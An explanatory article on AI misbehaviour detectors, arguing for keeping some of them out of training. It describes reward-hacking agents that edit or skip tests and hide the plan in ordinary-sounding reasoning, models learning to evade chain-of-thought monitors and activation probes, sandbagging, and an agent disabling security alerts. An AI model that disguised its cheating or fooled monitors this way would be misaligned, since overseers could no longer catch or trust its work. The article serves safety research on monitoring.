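# Using misbehaviour detectors only at deployment, and keeping them out of training

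## Detectors and the two ways they are used

A misbehaviour detector scores an AI model's output, reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. The model may misbehave at a user's request, such as by helping with a cyberattack, or on its own initiative, such as by disabling a programming test in order to pass it. Developers of large language models can use a detector in two ways. They can penalise the model during training whenever the detector flags misbehaviour, or they can leave the model unchanged and use the detector to block or flag individual outputs after deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes research in which monitoring became unreliable after developers optimised a system on a monitor's scores. This concern is the reason for the advice to use some detectors only at deployment.

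### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts the text better. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

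Developers next fine-tune the model on examples. They collect prompts, pair each with a response they want, and adjust the weights to make that response more probable given the prompt. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives the standard quantity to minimise as $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the wanted response and $\theta$ the weights. The model learns only from these pairs, so whoever picks them has a lot of influence over the result.

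In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A grader, which may be another model or a simple program, gives each response a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses a version of GRPO, a popular algorithm, in which the model answers the same question eight times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. Answers that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, that question has no effect on the weights.

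Reinforcement learning also produced the current reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended it. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean.

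The grader usually scores only the final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training then shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, by rewarding the answers it leads to, so it may contain things the model has learnt to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Older chat models also reasoned step by step when asked, but that reasoning was part of the reply and had to look as helpful and harmless as the rest of it. Korbak and colleagues add that even a reasoning model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation behind an answer.

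### What detectors read

The most familiar detectors are output classifiers, which read the text between user and model and score it for harmful content. Many are small language models fine-tuned for this job. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes several that protect Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, including one that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

Text alone gives little basis for judging an agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers often prompt a general-purpose language model to read the record of the agent's run and look for misbehaviour, and its accuracy depends heavily on how much of the record it gets. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes monitors that see one message at a time and others that see the whole conversation so far. Access to the agent's chain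 of thought may matter more. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model on coding tasks and caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning model often stated its plan in plain words, whereas a fault planted in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find by reading the code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same advantage in almost every setting, using a later and larger set of 13 evaluations.

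Activation probes work on numbers instead of text. While a model processes a passage, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Developers record these for passages that they have already labelled harmful or harmless and fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, has a single vector $w$ and averages its product with the activations $x_j$ over the $n$ tokens of the passage:

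$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

A further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the system intervenes if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched the accuracy of language-model classifiers with probes that used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also tried using the probe alone for cases with very high or very low scores and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Both these probes and the ones in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) are applied to the incoming request, before the model has answered or done anything. They detect malicious users, so their accuracy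 doesn't measure how well a probe would detect a model's own deceit.

### When a verdict trains the model

A detector's verdict is a training signal if it changes the model's weights. It can do so through a reward, a gradient (the calculated direction in which to move each weight), or the choice of examples that the model learns from. In deployment, the verdict affects one output or one run and leaves the weights unchanged. A filter blocks or replaces the output before it takes effect. A monitor raises a flag for review, perhaps by a person, and may hold the output back in the meantime. If the flag concerns an agent, the response can be to stop the run. Researchers tend to call every detector a monitor, including those that developers train against.

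Fitting a probe and blocking an agent's command can both look like training, but neither trains the model in this sense. Fitting a probe changes the probe and leaves the model whose activations it reads unchanged. A filter that blocks a command may well alter what the agent does next, since the agent sees an error message and tries another approach, but this change depends on the text of that run and does not persist after it ends.

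The clearest case of using a detector in training is lowering the reward each time it fires. OpenAI tried this with the chain-of-thought monitor described above. The agent cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Suppose a filter blocks a deployed model's reply, the user gets a refusal, and the system deletes both the reply and the filter's result. The model's weights don't change, so this is deployment use, however many replies the filter blocks.

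Suppose the company stores the blocked reply instead of deleting it, and some months later an engineer builds a fine-tuning set from stored conversations, leaving out everything the filter blocked. This is training use, even though the detector ran only in deployment and nobody wrote a penalty into a reward function. The detector helped choose the data the next model learns from, so that model's weights differ from those it would have had if the blocked replies had stayed in.

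The third case is mathematically close to the first. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the removal of bad examples as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which examples with a positive reward count in proportion to it and all others count for nothing. The engineer's rule is an instance of this, with a reward of 1 for every reply the filter passed and 0 for every reply it blocked. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a Korean language model, describes a similar practice, in which a language model scores part of the fine-tuning data for helpfulness and safety and the developers discard the low-scoring examples.

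The best available comparison suggests that choosing examples this way influences the model less than a reward does. Chaudhry used the same answer-checking program to supply the reward for GRPO and, separately, to pick out correct answers for the model to learn from. The untrained base model had already written these answers, 192 to each question. On the held-out problems, reinforcement learning finished 8 to 11 percentage points ahead, presumably in part because GRPO also learns from failures, which the selection method throws away. Repeating the selection over three rounds, each with fresh answers from the latest version of the model, closed about 30% of the gap on one set of questions. The experiment used a single small model and an artificial counting task, and its checker looked for wrong answers, not misbehaviour, so the figures are little guide to how strongly a misbehaviour filter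 would affect a model. They do give some reason to think that repeated selection has a stronger effect than a single pass.

### How to count a detector's errors

Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, and calls the false positive rate the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it can be very low even when recall and the false positive rate look good.

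In an invented example, a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All outputs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The 90 correct flags sit among about 10,000 false ones, which makes the precision 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. In general, if a fraction $b$ of outputs is bad, $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

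$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

and when $b$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless $f$ is tiny too. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the detector could afford only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless outputs.

Developers of real systems aim for a false positive rate well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes systems set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. If nearly all of those conversations are harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.1%. In the example above, that rate would raise precision to roughly 8%, with recall still at 90%.

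The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens after the detector flags a reply. If the detector in the table is a filter, 9,999 harmless replies never reach their users. If it is a monitor and people review every flag, they read about 112 cases for each real one, and may stop reading carefully long before they reach it. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then the detector misses more misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off across the 22 language models they tested as detectors, where those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

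### Detector validity

Recall and the false positive rate depend on the model being monitored as well as the detector. Detector validity here means how well a detector's score tracks real misbehaviour by the particular model it currently monitors. OpenAI similarly calls monitorability, a monitor's ability to predict a model's behaviour from what it can read, a "two-sided property" of the monitor and the agent. A change to either one can alter monitorability.

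Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect insecure code and other safety violations in programming tasks, and tested it on the same outputs before and after. Its miss rate on these violations fell from 59% to zero. On coding tasks where the misbehaviour was gaming the evaluation, it missed 86% of cases after fine-tuning.

Changes to the model are harder to notice because the detector keeps returning scores. Probes depend on the model most clearly, since developers fit them to one network's activations, and fine-tuning can shift those activations. The shifted activations may still contain the information the probe used. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a new linear probe fitted to each fine-tuned version of a model separated harmful from harmless text nearly as well as a probe on the original model. But this does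 not show that the original probe would still work after fine-tuning.

A fall in the number of flags can mean that the model has improved or that the detector has lost its validity. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports experiments that put monitors into the training objective. In one case, the probe's score stayed at its floor while the model was still cheating in every run. Only a separate check on the model's behaviour can distinguish the two explanations.

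## Why training against a detector weakens it

Training against a detector can make a model misbehave less. It can also cause obfuscation, where the model keeps misbehaving but stops showing the signs that the detector relies on.

### Two ways to lower the score

Suppose a developer rewards a model for succeeding at a task and wants to discourage misbehaviour along the way. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

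$$R_{\text{train}} = R - \lambda D$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $D$ is the detector's score for the attempt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by lowering $D$ in two ways. It can stop misbehaving, or it can keep misbehaving and change only what the detector reads, such as the wording of its chain of thought.

The training algorithm can't distinguish honest success from cheating that escapes the detector. In a hypothetical example, GRPO compares eight attempts at a coding task, with a reward of 1 for passing the test and a penalty of 1 whenever the detector fires. In five attempts, the model cheats and writes about it in its chain of thought. These pass the test but trigger the detector, so they earn 0. In one attempt, the model cheats without mentioning it, escapes the detector and earns 1. Of the two honest attempts, one passes and earns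 1, and the other fails and earns 0. The group's average is 0.25. The unmentioned cheat and the honest success are both 0.75 above that average, so the algorithm reinforces them equally.

The same thing is visible in the mathematics. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a GRPO-style update that in their experiments reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid z_{i,<t}, q)\right]$$

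where $q$ is the prompt, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $z_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is that attempt's reward minus the group's average. The inner sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make the whole attempt more probable, from the first word of the reasoning to the last word of the answer. If the developer adds a detector to the reward, it affects this update only through the number $A_i$. That number is the same whether $D$ was low because the model behaved well or because the detector missed something.

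Developers can train against a probe more directly, using the gradient of its score, because the score is a smooth function of the model's activations. That gradient points towards whatever shift in the activations lowers the score fastest, which may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Over many updates, the behaviour with the highest average total tends to take over, provided the model produces it often enough for training to find it. Let honest attempts earn $h$ on average from the task and cheating attempts earn $c$. The detector flags honest attempts at its false positive rate $f$, open cheating at the rate $r$ and disguised cheating at the rate $m$. Honest work then pays better than open cheating if

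$$\lambda (r - f) > c - h$$

and better than disguised cheating if

$$\lambda (m - f) > c - h$$

When $r$ is close to 1, a moderate penalty is enough to satisfy the first inequality. But a good disguise makes $m$ about equal to $f$, so the left side of the second inequality is about zero however large $\lambda$ is. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and the detector flags 95% of open cheats but only 2% of honest attempts and of disguised cheats. With $\lambda = 1$, the average totals are 0.38 for honesty, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.98 for disguised cheating. With $\lambda = 5$, they are 0.30, −3.75 and 0.90. The larger penalty lowers the total for open cheating sharply, but disguised cheating still scores 0.60 more than honesty.

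Disguise is therefore the easier way to avoid detection when the task reward still favours the misbehaviour ($c > h$) and the detector reads something the model can alter without losing that reward. If the developers repair the test so that cheating fails, $c$ drops below $h$ and the model gains nothing from disguise. A model can often leave a simple cheat out of its chain of thought and still carry it out. If the cheat is editing the test file, though, it is harder to hide from a detector that looks for edits to that file.

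### OpenAI's experiment

The founding experiment on this problem is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind the OpenAI results already mentioned. The experiment has two parts, each on a different model.

The first part compares how well GPT-4o detected a frontier model's cheating with and without access to that model's chain of thought. While training on coding tasks, the frontier model found two ways to pass nearly every task without solving it. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. A simple text search could find traces of both afterwards, so the researchers had a reliable count to measure the monitor against. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it read only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it also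 read the chain of thought. Precision was similar, at 81% and 77% respectively. A smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, caught only 12% with full access, though it often failed to give a verdict.

Even the better monitor made mistakes that look easy to exploit. In the two missed cases the paper examines, GPT-4o identified the cheat but did not flag it, in one case because the agent had also written some working code, and in the other because GPT-4o judged that the skipped tests covered optional features.

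In the second part, Baker and colleagues made a monitor part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task, in which the agent gets a small codebase with failing tests and earns a reward if it makes them all pass. The agent was able to edit the test files, although the prompt forbade it. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's edits to the tests. This count would miss programs that hard-code the expected answers, but it doesn't depend on the monitor, so the researchers could use it to measure how much cheating the monitor missed. The monitor was again GPT-4o, this time reading only the chain of thought.

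The agent trained without a penalty for being flagged cheated more and more as training went on, and the monitor's recall rose to almost 100% because the agent wrote its plans down so openly. A second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag it. This agent cheated less than the first and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In an example OpenAI published, the agent's chain of thought works through several possible causes of a failing test and sounds like ordinary debugging. The agent then replaces the test's only check with a statement that does nothing.

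The paper's contrast between low and excessive optimisation refers to the amount of training, not the strength of the penalty, since the experiment used only one reward rule. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more. Problems began about a quarter of the way through.

The timing is clearest in a test where each agent could retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. After the first quarter of training, cheating became more and more common in the penalised agent's accepted attempts, but stayed at the same low rate in the unpenalised agent's. The unpenalised agent became less useful, however. By the middle of training, it often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries, because it nearly always cheated and nearly always admitted it. An imperfect monitor misses some cheating whether it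 is used in training or only at deployment. When it is used in training, reinforcement learning can also make the missed cheating more common, if that cheating is easier to learn and better rewarded than honest work.

Baker and colleagues say that training against the monitor for a while and stopping before obfuscation sets in would give a more capable and equally safe model, if developers could see when to stop. The researchers could see this only because they had built tasks with an easily counted cheat. In realistic training, with many kinds of task and unknown kinds of cheating, nobody has such a count. OpenAI therefore advised developers of frontier models against strong pressure on the chain of thought, and urged extreme caution even with light pressure.

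The fall to near zero happened partly because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions. A monitor that could see them would have been able to read the edited test, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such crude cheats could succeed only because this one couldn't. More elaborate cheats may also be hard to carry out without writing the plan down somewhere. They predict that this protection will weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning. The experiment itself shows obfuscation only in the written reasoning, which is the easiest part of the agent's output to alter.

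Researchers outside OpenAI have since found the same effect. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced it with open models in two environments. One used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of programming exercises that a model could solve either honestly or by cheating. In the other, Largest Island, a model could earn the reward only by cheating. Yan and Hewitt list four further studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which chains of thought became obfuscated under pressure from a monitor.

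A monitor's low recall at the end of training is not enough to show that a penalty caused it. Yan and Hewitt rewarded models for the wrong behaviour on three tasks, without any monitor in the reward, and their monitor still flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts on average. Baker and colleagues can rule out that recall would have been low anyway, because their monitor almost always caught the agent they trained without the penalty.

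### Scores of zero with and without cheating

In practice, a developer who uses a detector to penalise a model will watch the detector's score to see whether the penalty is working. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (October 2026), Zhe Zhou and Tianhua Tao tested how informative that score is after a model has been trained against the detector.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on MBPP programming problems. Each problem came with one visible test and two hidden ones. The reward depended on the visible test, so the model could earn it with a program that just returned the answer that test expected. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

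One of the monitors was a linear probe on the model's activations. Two others exploited a difference in timing. A model that means to return a fixed answer can do so from the start, whereas a general program should take shape as the model reasons. To measure this, Zhou and Tao cut the chain of thought short, made the model answer at once, and checked whether the code matched the program it had eventually written. They repeated this four times at each cut. A monitor called Self-Commitment Latency, or SCL, used five cuts between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning and combined the results as

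$$\psi = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the share of answers at cut $j$ that matched the final program and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. A high $\psi$ means that the model had settled on its answer early. The other monitor, Cut, used only the cut at 25%, which took about a fifth of the computation.

Before using the monitors in training, the researchers tested them on 256 attempts by a model trained without any monitor, half of them cheats. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen cheat higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.775, SCL 0.751 and Cut 0.732, so all three were usable, though none was very accurate. A fourth monitor, a language model that judged the text, scored 0.505, and the researchers did not use it in training.

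For SCL and Cut, the training reward was

$$R_{\text{train}} = R - \max(z, 0)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeded the average for its group of eight. Each monitor had three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. The table gives the results for 128 attempts at the end of each run. Attempts in neither of the last two columns failed the visible test.

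| Monitor in the reward | Seed | Monitor's score at the end | Cheated | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe | 0 | about $10^{-9}$ | 95.3% | 0.8% |
| Probe | 1 | about $10^{-9}$ | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| Probe | 2 | about $10^{-9}$ | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| SCL | 0 | 0 (median) | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 (median) | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 (median) | 88.3% | 3.1% |
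| Cut | 0 | 0 (median) | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 (median) | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 (median) | 9.4% | 34.4% |

All six runs with SCL or Cut ended with a median score of zero, while their cheating rates ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. A developer who saw only the median could not have told the best of these models from the worst. The average score was no better a guide, since the Cut run with by far the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

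The change in the detector is clearest in a comparison between the model trained without a monitor and the SCL run with seed 1. Both models cheated in more than 90% of their attempts, but the median SCL score was 1 for the model trained without a monitor and 0 for the model trained against SCL.

The chains of thought suggest how this happened. All 128 attempts in the SCL run with seed 1 opened with nearly the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, which delayed the answer until after the early cuts. The model still cheated in the same way, returning the visible test's expected answer in 119 of its 120 cheats. The other two runs with heavy cheating also had stock openings. The explanation is incomplete for one of them, SCL with seed 2, because 86 of its 113 cheats were of another kind that the researchers did not identify.

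The penalty was designed in a way that made a score of zero easy to reach. It compares each attempt only with the others in its group, so a group incurs no penalty if all its attempts settle late, or if they all settle early. The pressure is always towards settling later than the rest of the group. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this, and base their argument on the fact that a score of zero occurred both with little cheating and with a great deal of it.

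In the three runs where cheating stayed below 16%, the models had evidently kept trying to solve the problems. Of the programs that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden ones, and a manual check of 90 failed programs found that 88 were real attempts at a general solution. But these runs don't establish that the penalty prevents cheating. Training stopped after 120 steps, and one SCL run had switched to heavy cheating only at step 96, so the three might have switched too with more time.

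The probe runs failed for an unrelated reason. In the preliminary test, the probe read the activations at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, with the answer "Yes", and the probe read the last token of this added text instead. Its score there was about $10^{-9}$ from the first recorded step, before the model could have learned to lower it. The models trained and cheated almost as if there were no monitor. These runs therefore give no evidence on whether a correctly placed probe would have reduced cheating. They do show that a detector can pass its test but have no effect in training because of a software mismatch, and that the resulting low score can be mistaken for success.

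Three runs per monitor are enough to show that a score of zero can accompany very different behaviour, but too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs or to rank SCL against Cut. Even if all three runs with one monitor had ended in heavy cheating and none with the other had, the difference would not have been statistically significant ($p = 0.1$). The runs also used very weak regularisation, so the algorithm did little to keep the model close to its starting point. In an earlier and broader set of experiments, from which Zhou and Tao took their set-up, cheating and evasion of probes were common under such settings, whereas stronger regularisation combined with larger penalties produced honest models.

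### When the two rewards conflict

Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) try to predict when optimising a chain of thought is dangerous. Their paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, classifies cases by how the reward for the chain of thought relates to the reward for the outcome. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, when the two rewards conflict, the model can stop discussing the unwanted behaviour while continuing it. Yan and Hewitt also cite the paper on obfuscation when the rewards conflict.

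Coding tasks can illustrate all three relations. If the developer rewards reasoning that considers unusual inputs, and the tests include such inputs, the same habit earns both rewards and they are aligned. If a reward for laying out the reasoning in numbered steps has no bearing on whether the program passes, the two rewards are orthogonal. A penalty for reasoning about weaknesses in the tests conflicts with the task reward if exploiting those weaknesses is the surest way to pass. OpenAI's experiment involved a conflict, because the agent earned more reward by editing the tests and the monitor penalised it for thinking about doing so.

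The danger therefore depends on the task as well as on the detector and the size of the penalty. If the tests are sound, cheating earns no reward ($c < h$ in the terms used above), so a penalty on talk of cheating does not conflict with the task reward. One exploitable test is enough to create a conflict. Developers who train on a large collection of tasks are unlikely to know which of them can be exploited. OpenAI's researchers learnt of the two cheats that affected nearly all of their tasks only after the model had started using them.

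### Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

A developer who has spoiled one detector by training against it may still have others. Baker and colleagues point out that if one monitor fails on a chain of thought and another succeeds, the text still contains the relevant information and the first monitor was unable to use it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that none of them can read.

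*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports the most encouraging result. After its models had learnt to fool a monitor that read their reasoning, linear probes on the activations from that reasoning still had high recall. The models had stopped writing about the cheat, but their activations still contained information about it. The study concludes that monitoring activations is more robust than monitoring text when developers train on a combined task and monitor reward.

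It is uncertain how far this can be relied on, because a probe may depend on the text more than it appears to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for several kinds of misbehaviour, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.89 in the ordinary evaluation, where the outputs contained textual clues, but 0.51 on models trained to misbehave without mentioning it in their outputs. The AUROC of a bias probe fell from 0.74 to 0.58 in the same comparison. If obfuscated reasoning still contains small clues in its wording, some of the probes' success could come from those clues, and further training against the text monitor might remove the clues.

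Zhou and Tao's results include a small test of the same question. They applied their probe, now at the right position, to the models that had trained against SCL or Cut. Its average score was 0.75 on the model trained without a monitor. Two of the three runs with heavy cheating scored close to that, at 0.78 and 0.70, so learning to defeat SCL or Cut had not weakened the probe much. The third scored 0.25, well below the 0.46 the probe gave honest programs in the preliminary test. But this was the run with the unidentified kind of cheat, and a probe fitted to one kind of cheat may simply fail on another.

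Two studies had more worrying results. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) deliberately trained models to evade probes. The evasion extended to unseen probes of similar design, though some other types of probe still worked. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested a worst case, also created on purpose, in which evasion extended to unseen probes for other subjects, including deception. Stronger probes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

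These findings are compatible with probes performing well on obfuscated reasoning, because the two kinds of training put pressure on different things. A model penalised for the content of its chain of thought has to change its text, but the reward doesn't favour changing its activations more than the new text requires. The two 2025 studies trained models on objectives that directly favoured evading probes. Gupta and Jenner call their work a stress test of the monitors, not a realistic picture of ordinary training. There is also some evidence that milder pressure does less harm. In the experiment on alignment through probes described earlier, newly fitted probes worked nearly as well on the trained models as on the original.

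This evidence suggests that a model that has learned to evade one detector is most likely to evade others that examine the same thing in a similar way. A developer who has trained against a text monitor can reasonably hold back a probe for deployment, although the evidence comes from a few artificial tasks. A held-back probe is much less useful if the developer has trained against another probe. Fitting a new probe after training may not fix this, because the probes that failed in McGuinness and colleagues' experiments included some fitted to the final model.

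## The argument for blocking and flagging without training

A developer who keeps a detector out of training expects it to work as well in deployment as it did in testing. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. The detector is valid for the model as it now is.
2. Blocking or flagging an output leaves the model's weights unchanged.
3. No other route carries the detector's verdicts into later weights.
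4. Deployment resembles the conditions in which the developers tested the detector.

If all four are true, the detector stays valid. To see why, write recall as a function of the things it depends on:

$$r(D, \theta, X) = \Pr(D \text{ flags } y \mid y \text{ is bad}), \qquad x \sim X,\quad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the detector, $\theta$ the model's weights, $X$ the mix of situations the model meets, $x$ one of those situations and $y$ the model's output in it. If $D$, $\theta$ and $X$ stay the same, so do recall and the false positive rate. Premise 1 is that both rates are good to begin with. Premises 2 and 3 concern $\theta$, and premise 4 concerns $X$.

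This can work even if the model is dishonest. However often the model tries to deceive the detector, the recall measured in tests will still hold in deployment, as long as the model tries the same things in both. Researchers in AI control rely on measures such as blocking and monitoring for safety because they do not assume that the model is trustworthy. Similarly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company makes heavy use of isolated environments during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

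Premise 3 excludes only changes that favour evading this particular detector. A new model has new weights, so the detector's recall may change even if none of its verdicts influenced the training data. Developers therefore have to establish premise 1 again for each model they release, and OpenAI does evaluate monitorability during training and before deployment.

### Evidence that would refute each premise

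Premise 1 is false if the detector misses a lot of the current model's misbehaviour. To find out, developers need a way to recognise misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the detector. In its early experiment, for example, OpenAI undid the agent's edits to the tests and ran them again. Developers also need enough misbehaviour to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect those failures.

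monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment if it occurred, which is premise 1 applied to a single, very serious kind of misbehaviour. Another is that the monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its models. The four premises don't cover this. A detector can be perfectly valid and catch nothing because nobody switched it on.

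Premise 2 is the easiest to check. The developer can compare the model's weights before and after a period of use, and any difference refutes the premise. A system that keeps learning from its users during deployment would fail this check.

Evidence against premise 3 is harder to find because any influence the detector has on training would pass through stored data and people's decisions. The premise would be false if the contents of a training set depended on the detector's verdicts. It is less clear whether using the verdicts to make decisions about training runs would also refute it. OpenAI uses flags when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) suggests using probe findings to repair faulty training environments.

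Premise 4 is false if the detector's recall is lower in deployment than in the tests. Kramár and colleagues found that this can happen to probes when inputs become much longer. To measure recall in deployment, someone has to examine a sample of the outputs that the detector passed, because the flagged outputs contain no misses.

A fall in the number of flags doesn't confirm any of these premises, because the model may only be hiding its misbehaviour better, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* also warns.

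### The comparison with a held-out test set

Machine learning researchers routinely keep what they use to measure a model separate from what they use to train it. When they build a classifier, they split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the classifier, and a test set, which they put aside. The classifier's accuracy on the training set is usually too high, since it may have adapted to quirks of those examples. The test set gives a fair estimate because they didn't fit anything to it.

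Researchers can spoil a test set without training on it. Suppose they build 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and measure them all on the same 400 examples. Chance alone gives each measurement a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. A researcher who picks that classifier and reports its score overstates its accuracy by 4 points, although no training algorithm ever touched the test examples. On a fresh set, it would score about 80% again.

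A detector kept out of training is like the test set in this respect. If the training process never had access to the detector's scores, a low score can't result from the model adapting to them.

The comparison with a test set is imperfect, however, partly because a test set comes with correct answers, while a detector only produces guesses. If a classifier gets 80% on a test set, the researcher knows that the other 20% were errors, but if a detector passes 99% of a model's outputs, nobody knows how many of those were bad. Researchers need to test the detector against labels from some other source before they can interpret its results.

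A test set also has no effect on the classifier it measures, whereas a deployed filter acts on every output and its effects are visible. Users notice which requests are refused and reword them. An agent gets an error message in the middle of a task. Engineers hear complaints about harmless work that the filter stopped, and may lower its sensitivity. Each of these can change the situations in which the detector operates, even though the model's weights stay the same.

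Blocking hides information from the developers as well. If a filter stops an agent's first step towards a break-in, they never learn whether the agent would have gone through with it. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them. A monitor that only records its verdicts is much closer to a test set, because the run continues as it would have anyway. But it lets the harm happen unless somebody responds in time, so it isn't clearly better than a filter.

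Unlike a classifier, which can't tamper with its test set, an agent may have access to the systems that monitor it. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. The agent apparently wasn't trying to hide anything. It treated the alerts in its working environment like any other source of messages.

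OpenAI has another method that is more like a held-out test. Different models continue a fixed set of de-identified conversations from real use, starting from the same point, which removes the differences in users and tasks that make models hard to compare in live use. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses. The imitation isn't perfect, and an odd tool response may lead a model to identify the task as artificial and behave differently.

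### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes an internal system that is a large working example of monitoring without training on the verdicts. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, and human responders. Two press accounts of the post, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI*, give most of the details.

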